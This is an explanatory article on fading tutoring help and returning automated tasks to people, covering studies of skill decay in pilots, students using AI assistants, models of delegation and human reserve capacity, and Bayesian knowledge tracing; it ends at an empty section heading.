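# Withdrawing help and returning tasks to people: fading scaffolds and adaptive automation

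## What fading and task return are, and the problem they address

Fading and task return are two ways to design a machine so that its users can still do the work without it. Fading means giving learners less help as they become more competent. Task return means temporarily giving an automated task back to a person, either on a schedule or when some condition holds. Fading comes from teaching and tutoring software, while task return comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, particularly research on cockpits and control rooms.

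In a simple case of fading, an algebra program first shows a student a problem with every step worked out. It leaves one step blank in the next problem, then two, until the student solves a whole problem alone. LearnLab's *Fading* lists this alongside other kinds, such as feedback that arrives later and later. Human-factors researchers have tried task return in simulated flight. The automation monitors the cockpit instruments for faults, hands that job to the pilot for ten minutes midway through the flight, and then takes it back.

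The machine could have done the work in either case, probably better than the person. The designer holds back its help in the hope of good unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the assistance switched off.

### Where fading comes from

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term "scaffolding" in a study of a tutor helping young children build a wooden pyramid puzzle. A scaffold is temporary help that lets a person do what they cannot yet do alone. According to Barbara Rogoff's summary, reprinted in *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)*, the tutor had to simplify the task, point out mistakes and demonstrate, but also win the child's interest, keep the child on the goal and hold down frustration.

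The word "fading" came later. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, credits it to Collins, Brown and Newman, who in 1989 described a master doing less once the learner has a grasp of the skill. Pea treats fading as part of what scaffolding means. If the support never ends, the activity is "distributed intelligence", an achievement of the person and the tool together. Pea does not object to this, since a lot of computer work is impossible without the computer, and the question of unaided ability hardly makes sense for such work. But by this definition, a chatbot that never stops writing a student's proofs is not a scaffold, even if the student finds it helpful.

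The classic way to fade help is the contingent shift rule, which gives more help after a person fails and less after they succeed. Wood and Wood (1999, *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*) built this rule into QUADRATIC, an algebra program for 14- and 15-year-olds. It had five levels of hint, from general feedback on the student's last action up to a demonstration of the next step. If a student made a correct move after a level 3 hint, the next hint on offer was level 2. If the student asked for more help instead, the program went to level 4. A human tutor who follows the rule does much the same using their own judgment, and gives the answer or shows the step after about three increasingly explicit cues.

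*Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, names three key characteristics of scaffolding: contingency, fading and transfer of responsibility. One can be present without another. A student who never improves could get perfectly contingent help for years without any fading. A program that drops one hint every week, whatever the student does, fades its help without being contingent. And a student may solve every problem alone while the software still picks the problems and checks the answers, which leaves a fair part of the responsibility with the software.

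Doing this well is hard even for people. In *The Why?*, a lecture first given in 2002, Wood (2021) describes how hard it is to suggest an action to a learner and then hold back from doing it oneself. Software doesn't have this difficulty, but timing its help is a problem because, as Wood and Wood explain, a program cannot detect whether a silent student is thinking, confused or resting. QUADRATIC left students to ask for help, which is risky because weaker students are often the last to realise they need it.

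The evidence for this influential rule is thin. It comes from an experiment that Wood, Wood and Middleton published in 1978, with 32 children in four groups of eight. The education writer Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, notes that the reported effects ran from 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, far too large to be believable. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 285 three-year-olds. They compared contingent teaching with demonstration, verbal instruction and a mixture of the two. Their tutors followed the instructions about as accurately as the original tutors had (68.9% against 70%), but the children who got contingent teaching did no better on their own afterwards than the other children.

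That result is hard to dismiss, although it concerns very young children and one construction task, and the lead author, Nienke Smit, told Hendrick that the children's attention may have been the problem. Smit's team also tested help that increases or decreases with each attempt, not help that is gradually withdrawn over weeks of study, so fading could still work even if the shift rule adds nothing. But designers can no longer justify the rule by citing the 1978 study.

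### Where task return comes from

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where the standard plan was to automate normal running and keep a human operator for abnormal conditions. She argued that this plan takes away the practice the operator would need. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long spell of only watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

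Operators' knowledge of the plant declines too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Losing a skill through lack of practice, as the earlier operators do, is called deskilling. Later operators never had the skills, which is a different problem and needs a different remedy.

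Bainbridge suggested letting the operator take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, which is the simplest form of task return. For plants where that was unrealistic, she suggested practice on a simulator. She offered these ideas as possibilities and had no experiment to show that they work.

She also described a second difficulty, less to do with skill. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for the process. Somebody who has to take over when the automation fails has not had this preparation. Operators also cannot solve the problem by watching more carefully, because even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025),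 in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, describe it as a loss of situation awareness, which leaves people less able to detect and respond to unexpected events.

Bainbridge's short period of manual control would happen on a schedule. Other researchers made the division of labour depend on the situation. Engineers had long used the "Fitts list", which permanently assigns each task to the human or the machine, whichever is better at it. Researchers also distinguish levels of automation within a task, where the machine may only display information, recommend an action, or act by itself. A level that the designer picks in advance is still fixed. In *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, a report for NASA, Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976) modelled the pilot and the computer as two imperfect servers working through one queue of tasks,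 and proposed that the allocation between them should change with the situation.

In *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations* (Chu and Rouse, 1979), the computer was a backup that took over responsibility when the person's workload became excessive and returned it when the workload was acceptable again. According to Bainbridge, the computer stepped in once one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or once three were waiting if the autopilot was on.

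This is adaptive automation, in which the system changes the machine's share of the work during operation by applying a rule. The trigger is the condition that makes the system take over a task or return it, here the length of the queue. In adaptable automation, the operator changes the share instead. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators did this unofficially, switching the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. The delegation share, written *p*, is the fraction of comparable tasks given to the machine, and it helps in comparing arrangements across many tasks. A person who hands over 80 of 100 similar reports works at *p* = 0.8.

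Rouse and his colleagues wanted the pilot and computer to perform well together, not to keep the pilot in practice. Their queue-length trigger does not factor in practice, so an overloaded operator gets the least of it, whether or not that operator's skills are slipping.

### Acquiring a skill, retaining it, and staying attentive

Discussions of these designs often merge three aims that need separate tests: helping people learn a skill, helping them keep a skill they already have, and keeping them attentive to the present situation.

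For acquisition, the test is whether people can do something after practice that they could not do before. Scores during practice are a poor guide to this. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) summarises a long line of learning research in which easier practice raises performance at the time without producing the strongest retention later. Measuring acquisition therefore requires a retention test, given without help days, weeks or months after practice ends. For a skill the person already has, the natural comparison is with their own earlier level, and the time scale may be years. Attention concerns the next few minutes, so the measure is whether the operator notices a fault during the session, and how soon.

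Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. A pilot with regular simulator sessions might fly well by hand and still not know, when the autopilot disengages, what the aircraft has been doing for the past hour. Ten minutes of watching the instruments may restore a pilot's attention, but it is only practice at monitoring, so it doesn't show that the pilot can still land without help. A trainee can watch every gauge and not know what to do about any of them. A student whose tutor fades its help perfectly may learn to solve equations alone, then take a job where software solves them and have lost the skill five years later.

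It is easy to confuse lost skill with inattention. Shukla and colleagues mention a flight crew who, after relying on automated settings, did not notice that their plane had drifted 70 miles off course, and they offer it as possible deskilling. It may have been, but it sounds at least as much like a crew who could navigate well and were not paying attention. If so, more navigation practice would not have helped them.

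### Recent evidence from AI assistance

These concerns were fairly specialised when automation was used in industrial plants and aircraft, and each tutoring program covered one subject. Language models can now do most school exercises and a large share of office work on request, so people can stop practising skills without anyone having planned it.

The best-known experiment is by Bastani and colleagues (2025), who gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this single-semester experiment with about 1,000 students, unrestricted access raised practice scores by 48% and lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. Trattner notes that a second version of the tutor, with safeguards that made it guide students through the work, removed most of the harm. The experiment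 can establish cause because it compared students with and without access under controlled conditions. Its result concerns acquisition, since the students with unrestricted access learned less than classmates who practised without GPT-4, but it does not show that they lost anything they had known before.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers working with a software library that was new to them. According to Trattner, randomly assigned AI assistance lowered the programmers' measured mastery of the library, and how they used the assistance seemed to matter. The evidence on how they used it is observational, because the experimenters did not assign people to ways of using it.

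Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, one group did twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant had been given the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" to get one. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who never had the AI solved 74% and skipped 11%. The researchers noticed a flaw in this experiment. They had excluded people who did badly in the practice phase, but weak participants with AI help did not do badly, so they stayed in the sample. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a pretest before offering any help. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% for the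 AI group against 77% for the others, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, again found that the AI group solved fewer problems (76% against 89%) and skipped more (8% against 1%).

The drop in unaided performance looks real, but the first experiment probably exaggerates it, and the evidence that people give up more easily is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, the loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. That fits the idea of a scaffold, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the difference could also come from the sort of person who asks for hints.

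These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, too short for anyone to lose their skill at fractions, and the test came straight after. The experiments probably capture some mixture of missed practice, lowered effort and perhaps annoyance at losing the tool, and Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts until the next day. Not every study finds harm. Trattner cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who saw AI help people in a decision-making task and then detected neither a loss of skill nor any carryover of learning once the help was gone.

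So far, the evidence over longer periods is observational. Rismanchian and colleagues used records from ALEKS, a mathematics learning platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to hand over. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The odds of a correct answer on supervised retention questions fell by 25%, with a wide margin of uncertainty (2% to 44%). The researchers inferred AI use from these patterns and did not observe it directly, but the fall in time did not appear under supervision, which is difficult to explain without AI.

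Only the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) concerns trained professionals and a skill they already had. According to Trattner, doctors at several centres working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. This fall of about a fifth is the closest evidence here to the loss Bainbridge had in mind. But the study is a before-and-after comparison with no random assignment, so changes in patients, workload or other factors could account for part or all of the fall. If AI was the cause, the result complicates the case for task return, because doctors were still doing some examinations without AI after it was introduced, and this was not enough to keep the detection rate up.

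## Choosing which skills to keep, and how much practice they need

If people practised everything a machine now does for them, they would lose most of the benefit of having it. A designer therefore has to choose which skills to keep, and it helps to separate three abilities that often share one name. In a team that maintains software with the help of AI, doing the task means writing a correct change to the code. Judging a result means noticing an error in a change written by a colleague or the AI. Taking over in a failure means working out what has gone wrong when the AI service is down or producing nonsense, and then carrying on without it.

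A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. A reviewer may catch errors in code they could no longer write, and a good programmer may struggle with a broken system they haven't looked at for months. Judging also involves several abilities. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses academic peer review as an example. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR rose by 59.8%, and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the list of area chairs, who reconcile conflicting reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so submissions per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. A single count of everyone who checks papers would not have shown this shortage. Gan and Gan want plans for human checking to name the specific errors people must be able to detect.

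### Which skills fade fastest

The standard summary of research on skill loss is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues. According to Gan and Gan, it showed that unused skills decline, and that skills for cognitive tasks and tasks requiring accuracy decline faster than skills for physical tasks.

Aviation has the clearest example. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, had them stop flying, and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether the same pattern appears in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation.

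In one study, 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with nearly 18,000 flying hours each on average, flew a simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. A co-pilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice. The pilots' hand flying was mostly fine. During the arrival phase, without the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows which control inputs to make), they went off course on 1 of 48 assignments and missed the assigned speed on 7 of 48. With everything switched on, the figures were 0 and 4. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised flying without the autopilot or flight director.

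Navigation went much worse. When the pilots had to use older radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, 15 of 16 could still tune the equipment, but only one completed the exercise without an error. Seven were wrong about the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot land must abandon the attempt. Three descended below the published minimum altitude. The pilots knew how to work the equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

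The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and introduced three instrument faults. When one altimeter went wrong, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 5 did not look at the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more. These pilots were much better at noticing a fault than at dealing with it, so nearly all of them would have passed a test that measured only noticing.

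The study is small, and it cannot show that these pilots were once better, because nobody had measured them earlier in their careers. The comparison between hand control and navigation is also uneven, because 11 of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, while none practised with the radio beacons. But the pilots in the 1971 study had stopped practising everything and showed the same difference between the two skills, so the difference is probably real.

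The cause of these problems is less clear. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who habitually stop following the flight while the automation is on lose the skill through disuse. Another possibility is that their minds wandered during the test. The researchers recommend more practice, among other remedies, but it would have to be the right kind. Pilots who said they rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the faults no better, and the researchers suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

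Hand control fades too. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual precision approach better than total experience did. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component, estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months if measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed and 11 months by a mixture. Many of the people in such studies had only recently learned the skill, so a pilot with decades of practice probably loses it more slowly.

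These figures do not cover purely mental work. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation on the same question, counts a skill as procedural only if the person carries out the action, which excludes reciting the steps. For workplace training more broadly, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 results and found a moderate average loss (an effect size of −0.38), but no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of disuse. Designers have no table showing how fast people lose a mental skill such as reviewing a contract.

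Regulators have set practice minimums anyway. Under the American rules that Gan and Gan describe, an airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days, and a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. A reactor operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. These rules are sensible for work that regulators have known for decades, but setting a minimum for a new kind of work requires some way to calculate the amount of practice from the rate of forgetting.

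### How much manual work holds a skill steady

Three recent mathematical models, all uncalibrated, address parts of this problem. The researchers chose the parameter values behind the figures below to illustrate a mechanism, rather than estimating them from records of real workers. The models can help show what the answer depends on, but their numbers are not suitable for setting policy.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, consider a person who delegates a share *p* of their tasks to an AI. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. Two things change it:

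- Practice raises skill in proportion to (1 − *p*)(1 − θ), the share of tasks the person does by hand times the distance they still have to improve.
- Disuse lowers skill in proportion to Δ*p*θ, the share handed over times the skill there is to lose. Δ is the strength of decay relative to learning.

For someone with a skill of 0.5, Δ = 2 means that one delegated task undoes the benefit of two tasks done by hand, while Δ = 0.1 means that it takes ten delegated tasks to undo the benefit of one.

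Suppose first that *p* never changes. Skill stops moving when the two effects balance, (1 − *p*)(1 − θ) = Δ*p*θ, and solving for θ gives

θ = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*).

Anyone who starts with some skill ends up at this level, whether they began above or below it. A designer would want to turn the formula around and ask how much a person may delegate while keeping a given skill:

*p* = (1 − θ) / (1 − θ + Δθ).

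To hold skill at 0.6 when Δ = 2, a person can delegate at most 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.2) = 0.25 of the tasks and must do the other three quarters. When Δ = 0.1, the limit rises to 0.4 / 0.46, or about 0.87, so doing 13 tasks in 100 is enough. The table shows the limit for a few other cases.

| Skill to hold | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
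| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Under a policy of "do one report in five yourself", skill would therefore stay at about 0.71 if Δ is 0.1 but fall to 0.11 if Δ is 2. The outcome depends heavily on Δ, which people rarely measure.

The forgetting studies do not supply Δ, because a half-life of 6.5 months describes only the decay. Δ also depends on how fast practice builds the skill, which depends on how much practice a given share amounts to. A radiologist who reads 1,000 scans a month and delegates 90% still reads 100, while a colleague with 20 scans a month and the same *p* reads two. The formula contains only the share, so the two radiologists need different values of Δ even though the skill is the same.

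Huang and Vishnoi do explain how to estimate Δ. In their invented example, a worker delegates 20% of tasks, and skill falls from 0.70 to 0.68 over one period. According to the full version of their equation, practice in that period should have raised skill by about 0.05, so disuse must have removed about 0.07, which corresponds to a Δ of roughly 2.4. The skill scores have to come from randomly chosen tasks done without AI, because people who pick which tasks to do by hand may keep the easy ones. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose periodic "AI-off" assessments for much the same purpose, and note that researchers seldom measure or report how unaided ability changes over time.

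### When people choose how much to hand over

Most people who use AI at work vary how much they delegate to it, and delegate more when it seems to go well. Huang and Vishnoi include this in their model by letting *p* rise whenever the AI performs better than the person would alone and fall whenever it performs worse.

In the long run, this produces two stable outcomes instead of a single resting point. The person either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or delegates everything and loses the skill. There is a tipping point between these outcomes, where the person is exactly as good as the AI and delegates just enough to stay there. The formula above gives the value of *p* at that point, with the AI's skill in place of θ.

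If an AI has a skill of 0.6 and Δ = 2, the tipping point is at *p* = 0.25. A worker who also starts at 0.6 and delegates 30% gets slightly too little practice and slips below the AI. The AI's work is now visibly better, so the worker delegates more, practises less and slips further. A colleague who starts with the same skill but delegates 20% improves a little, overtakes the AI, sees less reason to use it and keeps improving, so the two workers end up at opposite ends of the skill scale.

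A better AI makes the bad outcome easier to reach. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the tipping point for someone who matches it falls to 11%. The limit is no higher for less skilled people, so our worker at 0.6, who could safely start with anything under 25%, now has to start below 11%. Beginners are most at risk because even modest delegation can put them past the tipping point. The problem is hard to see in the results because the person and the AI together may at first do better than the person would have done alone. This period of apparent gain can last much longer with a better AI.

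Huang and Vishnoi tested several variations, partly by simulation. In one, people learn something from reading the AI's output, which raises the low-skill outcome above zero, but there are still two outcomes. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular equation, but it isn't evidence that real people behave this way. No experiment has yet followed workers for long enough to see whether they separate into two groups.

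Huang and Vishnoi analyse other remedies, such as a penalty for delegating, so this comparison between a fixed quota of manual work and leaving the choice to the user is an inference from their equations. With a fixed share, everybody with the same Δ ends at the same skill, whatever their early habits. A cap on delegation would do better still, because people could do more by hand if they wanted to. If the cap is below the tipping point (under 25% in the example with the weaker AI), the low-skill outcome disappears, since even someone who always delegates up to the limit eventually overtakes the AI. If the cap is higher, people can still drift up to it, but their skill settles at the level the cap supports instead of falling to zero.

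That is a real argument for quotas, but it has limits. A cap of 11% would lose most of the AI's value. Because Δ varies between people, a single cap for a whole workforce would be too strict for some and too lax for others. The model also counts every task done by hand as practice, but an employee who resents the quota may rush through the required cases and learn very little. Doing some work by hand may also not be enough to maintain a skill, which is one possible reading of Budzyń's colonoscopy study.

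### Better checkers and weaker reserves

Huang and Vishnoi model people who do a task, while Gan and Gan model an organisation whose people judge results, with an automatic checker that looks for the same errors and sometimes fails. The organisation knows that skill decays, and it bears the full cost of every missed error. It pays for the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost.

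Gan and Gan express the evidence from human reviewers and from the checker as distances, in standard deviations, between how sound work and flawed work look to whoever is checking. When sources are independent, the squares of these distances add up. With the best checker in their example, the checker contributes 16, the reviewers' trained skill 0.48 and ordinary background evidence 0.25. The total is 16.73, and its square root gives a combined distance of 4.09. If the reviewers raise false alarms on 5% of sound work, they catch 99.3% of errors at this distance. Without the checker, the total falls to 0.73 and the distance to 0.85, and the reviewers catch 21.5% of errors at the same false alarm rate.

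The reviewers contribute so little because the organisation had little reason to pay for more. The checker already catches nearly everything, so extra human skill prevents very few errors on a normal day. With a weaker checker, the same organisation keeps its reviewers in full practice.

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
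|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Good checkers still help on average. Over a long history that includes the failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. Accepting the weak reserve that comes with the best checker is therefore sensible for anyone who cares only about the average, but it is a terrible choice if a single missed error during an outage could be a disaster, or if an attacker can wait for an outage.

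An organisation in that position could set a minimum, for example that its people must always be able to catch half of all errors alone. In the same illustration, this minimum adds nothing to the cost with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. Even then, the best checker with compulsory practice costs less than half as much overall as the weakest checker, which keeps people busy. This result depends on the illustration's numbers and on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret, and improving one of those could make expertise more valuable.

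Gan and Gan also work out how large a reserve has to be when retraining takes time. Suppose people need a capability of 1 to meet the required standard, 10% of capability disappears each period, and training that begins when the checker fails first helps four periods later. The existing staff must cover four decisions: one immediately and one in each of the next three periods. If they start with capability *K*, they have *K*, then 0.9*K*, then 0.81*K*, then 0.729*K*. The last of these must still be at least 1, so

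*K* ≥ 1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

An organisation that starts with exactly the skill it needs will fall short by the second decision. If a fraction *q* of skill remains after each period and new training takes *L* periods to take effect, the starting stock must be the required capability divided by *q*^(*L* − 1). Doubling *L* to eight periods raises the stock from 1.372 to about 2.09. The organisation can hold less if training already scheduled will finish during the gap, or if checking by hand during the outage restores some skill. Unlike the figures in the table, this calculation does not depend on how the organisation makes its decisions. It uses only a decay rate, a training time and a required standard. Gan and Gan describe detection tests that could estimate the decay rate and the required capability.

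### When employers pay for practice

Practice reduces the employer's output today, and the worker can take the resulting skill to another job. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, ask when a profit-seeking firm would still give workers practice. Their model has two periods and a worker who is less productive than the AI. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker, and would choose none if only the present mattered.

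If the firm plans ahead, it wants someone who can step in when the AI fails. It sets a target skill level just high enough for this purpose. The least skilled workers get the most practice, because in the model they learn the most from it and their wages stay low. Workers who would remain above the target without practice get none. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm pays for less practice, since it will rarely need someone to step in.

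When the AI fails less often, workers also have fewer chances to learn, so they must be involved in more of the work to maintain their skill. With the learning and erosion rates that Singh and colleagues use in their figures, a worker must be involved in about 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and about 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The firm is therefore willing to pay less for practice when the worker needs more of it.

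Competition for staff can change who benefits from practice. If workers can move and firms cannot compete on pay, a job that builds skill attracts people, and the firm gains most by offering practice to workers who are already close to the AI's level. The least skilled may then lose out. If workers don't care much about the skill a job builds, firms invest less in that skill than they would if nobody could leave, because rivals get part of the benefit.

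This model assumes that workers at or above the AI's level never lose skill, however little they practise. That assumption is doubtful because it fits badly with the evidence on pilots, and it leaves out the experts whose decline worried Bainbridge.

Singh and colleagues also disagree with Gan and Gan about how a better AI affects practice. In Singh's model without job mobility, the amount of practice the firm pays for depends on how often the AI fails, but not on how well it works the rest of the time. In Gan and Gan's model, a better checker reduces practice even if it fails just as often. The results differ because Singh's worker matters as a replacement when the AI is off, while Gan and Gan's reviewers add information all the time, so a better checker makes them less useful. If both models are right about their own cases, employers will neglect both the skill of taking over and the skill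 of judging as systems become more reliable, but greater accuracy will lead them to neglect only judging.

Firms that do not pay for all the harm their errors cause will neglect both. In Gan and Gan's illustration with the intermediate checker, a firm that pays for 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for a firm that pays for all of it.

### Letting a skill lapse

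An obvious objection is that people have always let machines take over skills, and usually nobody is worse off. None of Casner's pilots practised navigating by radio beacon. If an aircraft has several independent ways of finding its position, it may be reasonable for pilots to skip this practice, and the time would be better spent on diagnosing faults.

The Huang and Vishnoi model supports the objection more than its title suggests. In the model, a person who never uses AI keeps improving until they are perfect, so they eventually beat any AI. The long-run loss from delegation follows from this assumption. Where the AI will remain better than even a well-practised person, delegating everything gives better results as long as the AI keeps working. Losing the skill then matters only if people need it for another purpose, such as covering an outage or checking the AI's work.

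Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve. A second, independent checker may be good enough, or the organisation may be able to postpone the decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time. It can also tolerate more false alarms during an outage. If reviewers flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organisation with the best checker catches 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure, up from 21.5%, without any extra skill. A company whose AI translator goes down for a day can usually send the documents the next day, but a flight crew with no reliable airspeed reading cannot wait.

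Organisations can easily overestimate such backups, though. Two checkers that rely on the same faulty reference material will miss the same errors. If every organisation in a field stops practising the same skill because it expects to hire outside experts, there will be nobody left to hire or to teach the next group. Rare failures are also hard to plan for, because an organisation's own history seldom shows how often they happen or how long they last.

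A skill can also be worth keeping because it supports another. People who only need to judge code, for example, may still need to practise writing it. Singh and colleagues report that the programmers who relied on AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment ended up worse at reading and debugging code unaided. They were learners, so this does not show that an experienced programmer who stops writing code will lose the ability to review it. But it suggests that people learn to judge partly by doing, and that new staff may need to do a good deal of work that the organisation has no other reason to give them.

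People can get this practice outside their routine work. Gan and Gan point to medical education, where simulation with deliberate practice has outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. Set exercises could similarly replace a lot of manual production, provided they include the odd and unfamiliar cases that people meet in real work.

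## Estimating what a person can do without help

Any rule for reducing help depends on a prediction of how the person will do without it. When a tutor withdraws a hint, the student has to manage that step alone, and when a system returns a task, the operator has to be able to do it. Even a fixed timetable depends on such a prediction, because a teacher who plans to stop giving hints after week three expects a typical student to be ready by then.

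While a person is getting help, the system can record only what the person and the help produce together, not what the person could do alone. That joint result can look excellent when the person has learned very little. A tutor that faded its help according to practice scores would have withdrawn it sooner from Bastani's students with unrestricted GPT-4 than from classmates who had learned more. Liu's team had a similar problem when their first experiment kept weak participants who had got through with the AI's help. Failure with help is better evidence than success, since someone who cannot do a task with hints is unlikely to do it without them.

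### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Tutoring software usually handles this problem with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson set out in 1995. According to the teaching notes *KT Learning Lab 1*, it is still the most widely used method of its kind at scale. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, explain how it works in a tutor for the programming language Lisp and in others for school mathematics. The designers break the subject into small rules, such as "to solve *ax* = *b*, divide both sides by *a*". For each student and each rule, the program keeps an estimate, here written *m*, of the probability that the student has learned the rule. A student either knows a rule or does not, with nothing in between. Each rule has four parameters:

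- The prior is the probability that the student knew the rule before starting.
- The learning rate, *t*, is the probability that a student who does not know the rule learns it at any one attempt.
- The slip, *s*, is the probability that a student who knows the rule still gets the step wrong.
- The guess, *g*, is the probability that a student who does not know the rule still gets it right.

Developers estimate these from the records of earlier students. After each answer, the program first revises *m* in the light of the evidence. If the answer was correct,

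*m*′ = *m*(1 − *s*) / [*m*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *m*)*g*],

and if it was wrong,

*m*′ = *ms* / [*ms* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*)].

It then allows for the chance *t* that a student who didn't know the rule learned it from this attempt, so the new estimate is *m*′ + (1 − *m*′)*t*. The usual threshold for mastery is 0.95, and a student keeps getting problems until the estimate for every rule in the section reaches it.

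With a prior of 0.3, a learning rate of 0.1, a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2, the probability that a student knows the rule and answers correctly is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability that the student doesn't know it but guesses correctly is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A correct answer therefore raises the estimate that the student knows the rule to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, and allowing for learning raises it to 0.69. Two more correct answers raise it to 0.98.

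If help gives a student without the skill a 0.8 chance of a correct answer, the guess parameter is 0.8, and the same three answers are much weaker evidence of the skill. The last column of the table shows the estimate if the program ignores the answers and only credits the student with learning at each attempt.

| Correct answers so far | Unaided (guess 0.2) | With help (guess 0.8) | Answers ignored |
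|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Most of the rise in the assisted column comes from the assumed learning, and the three answers add only 0.07. An unaided correct answer multiplies the odds that the student knows the rule by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, while an assisted one multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. About 13 assisted successes therefore provide as much evidence as one unaided success.

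Real tutoring systems handle help more crudely. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, they count only the first attempt at each step and usually score a request for help as an error. This stops students from reaching mastery by relying on hints, but it penalizes cautious students. With the numbers above, asking for one hint at the start lowers a student's estimate from 0.30 to 0.15, even if they only wanted to check.

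Neither correction works if the program has no record of the help. In the high schools that used the mathematics tutors, students at neighbouring computers helped each other, and Corbett and colleagues recognised this as a threat to the estimates. A chatbot in another window can provide even more unrecorded help. The tutor would then report 0.98 for a student whose answers justify only 0.56.

### How good the estimates are

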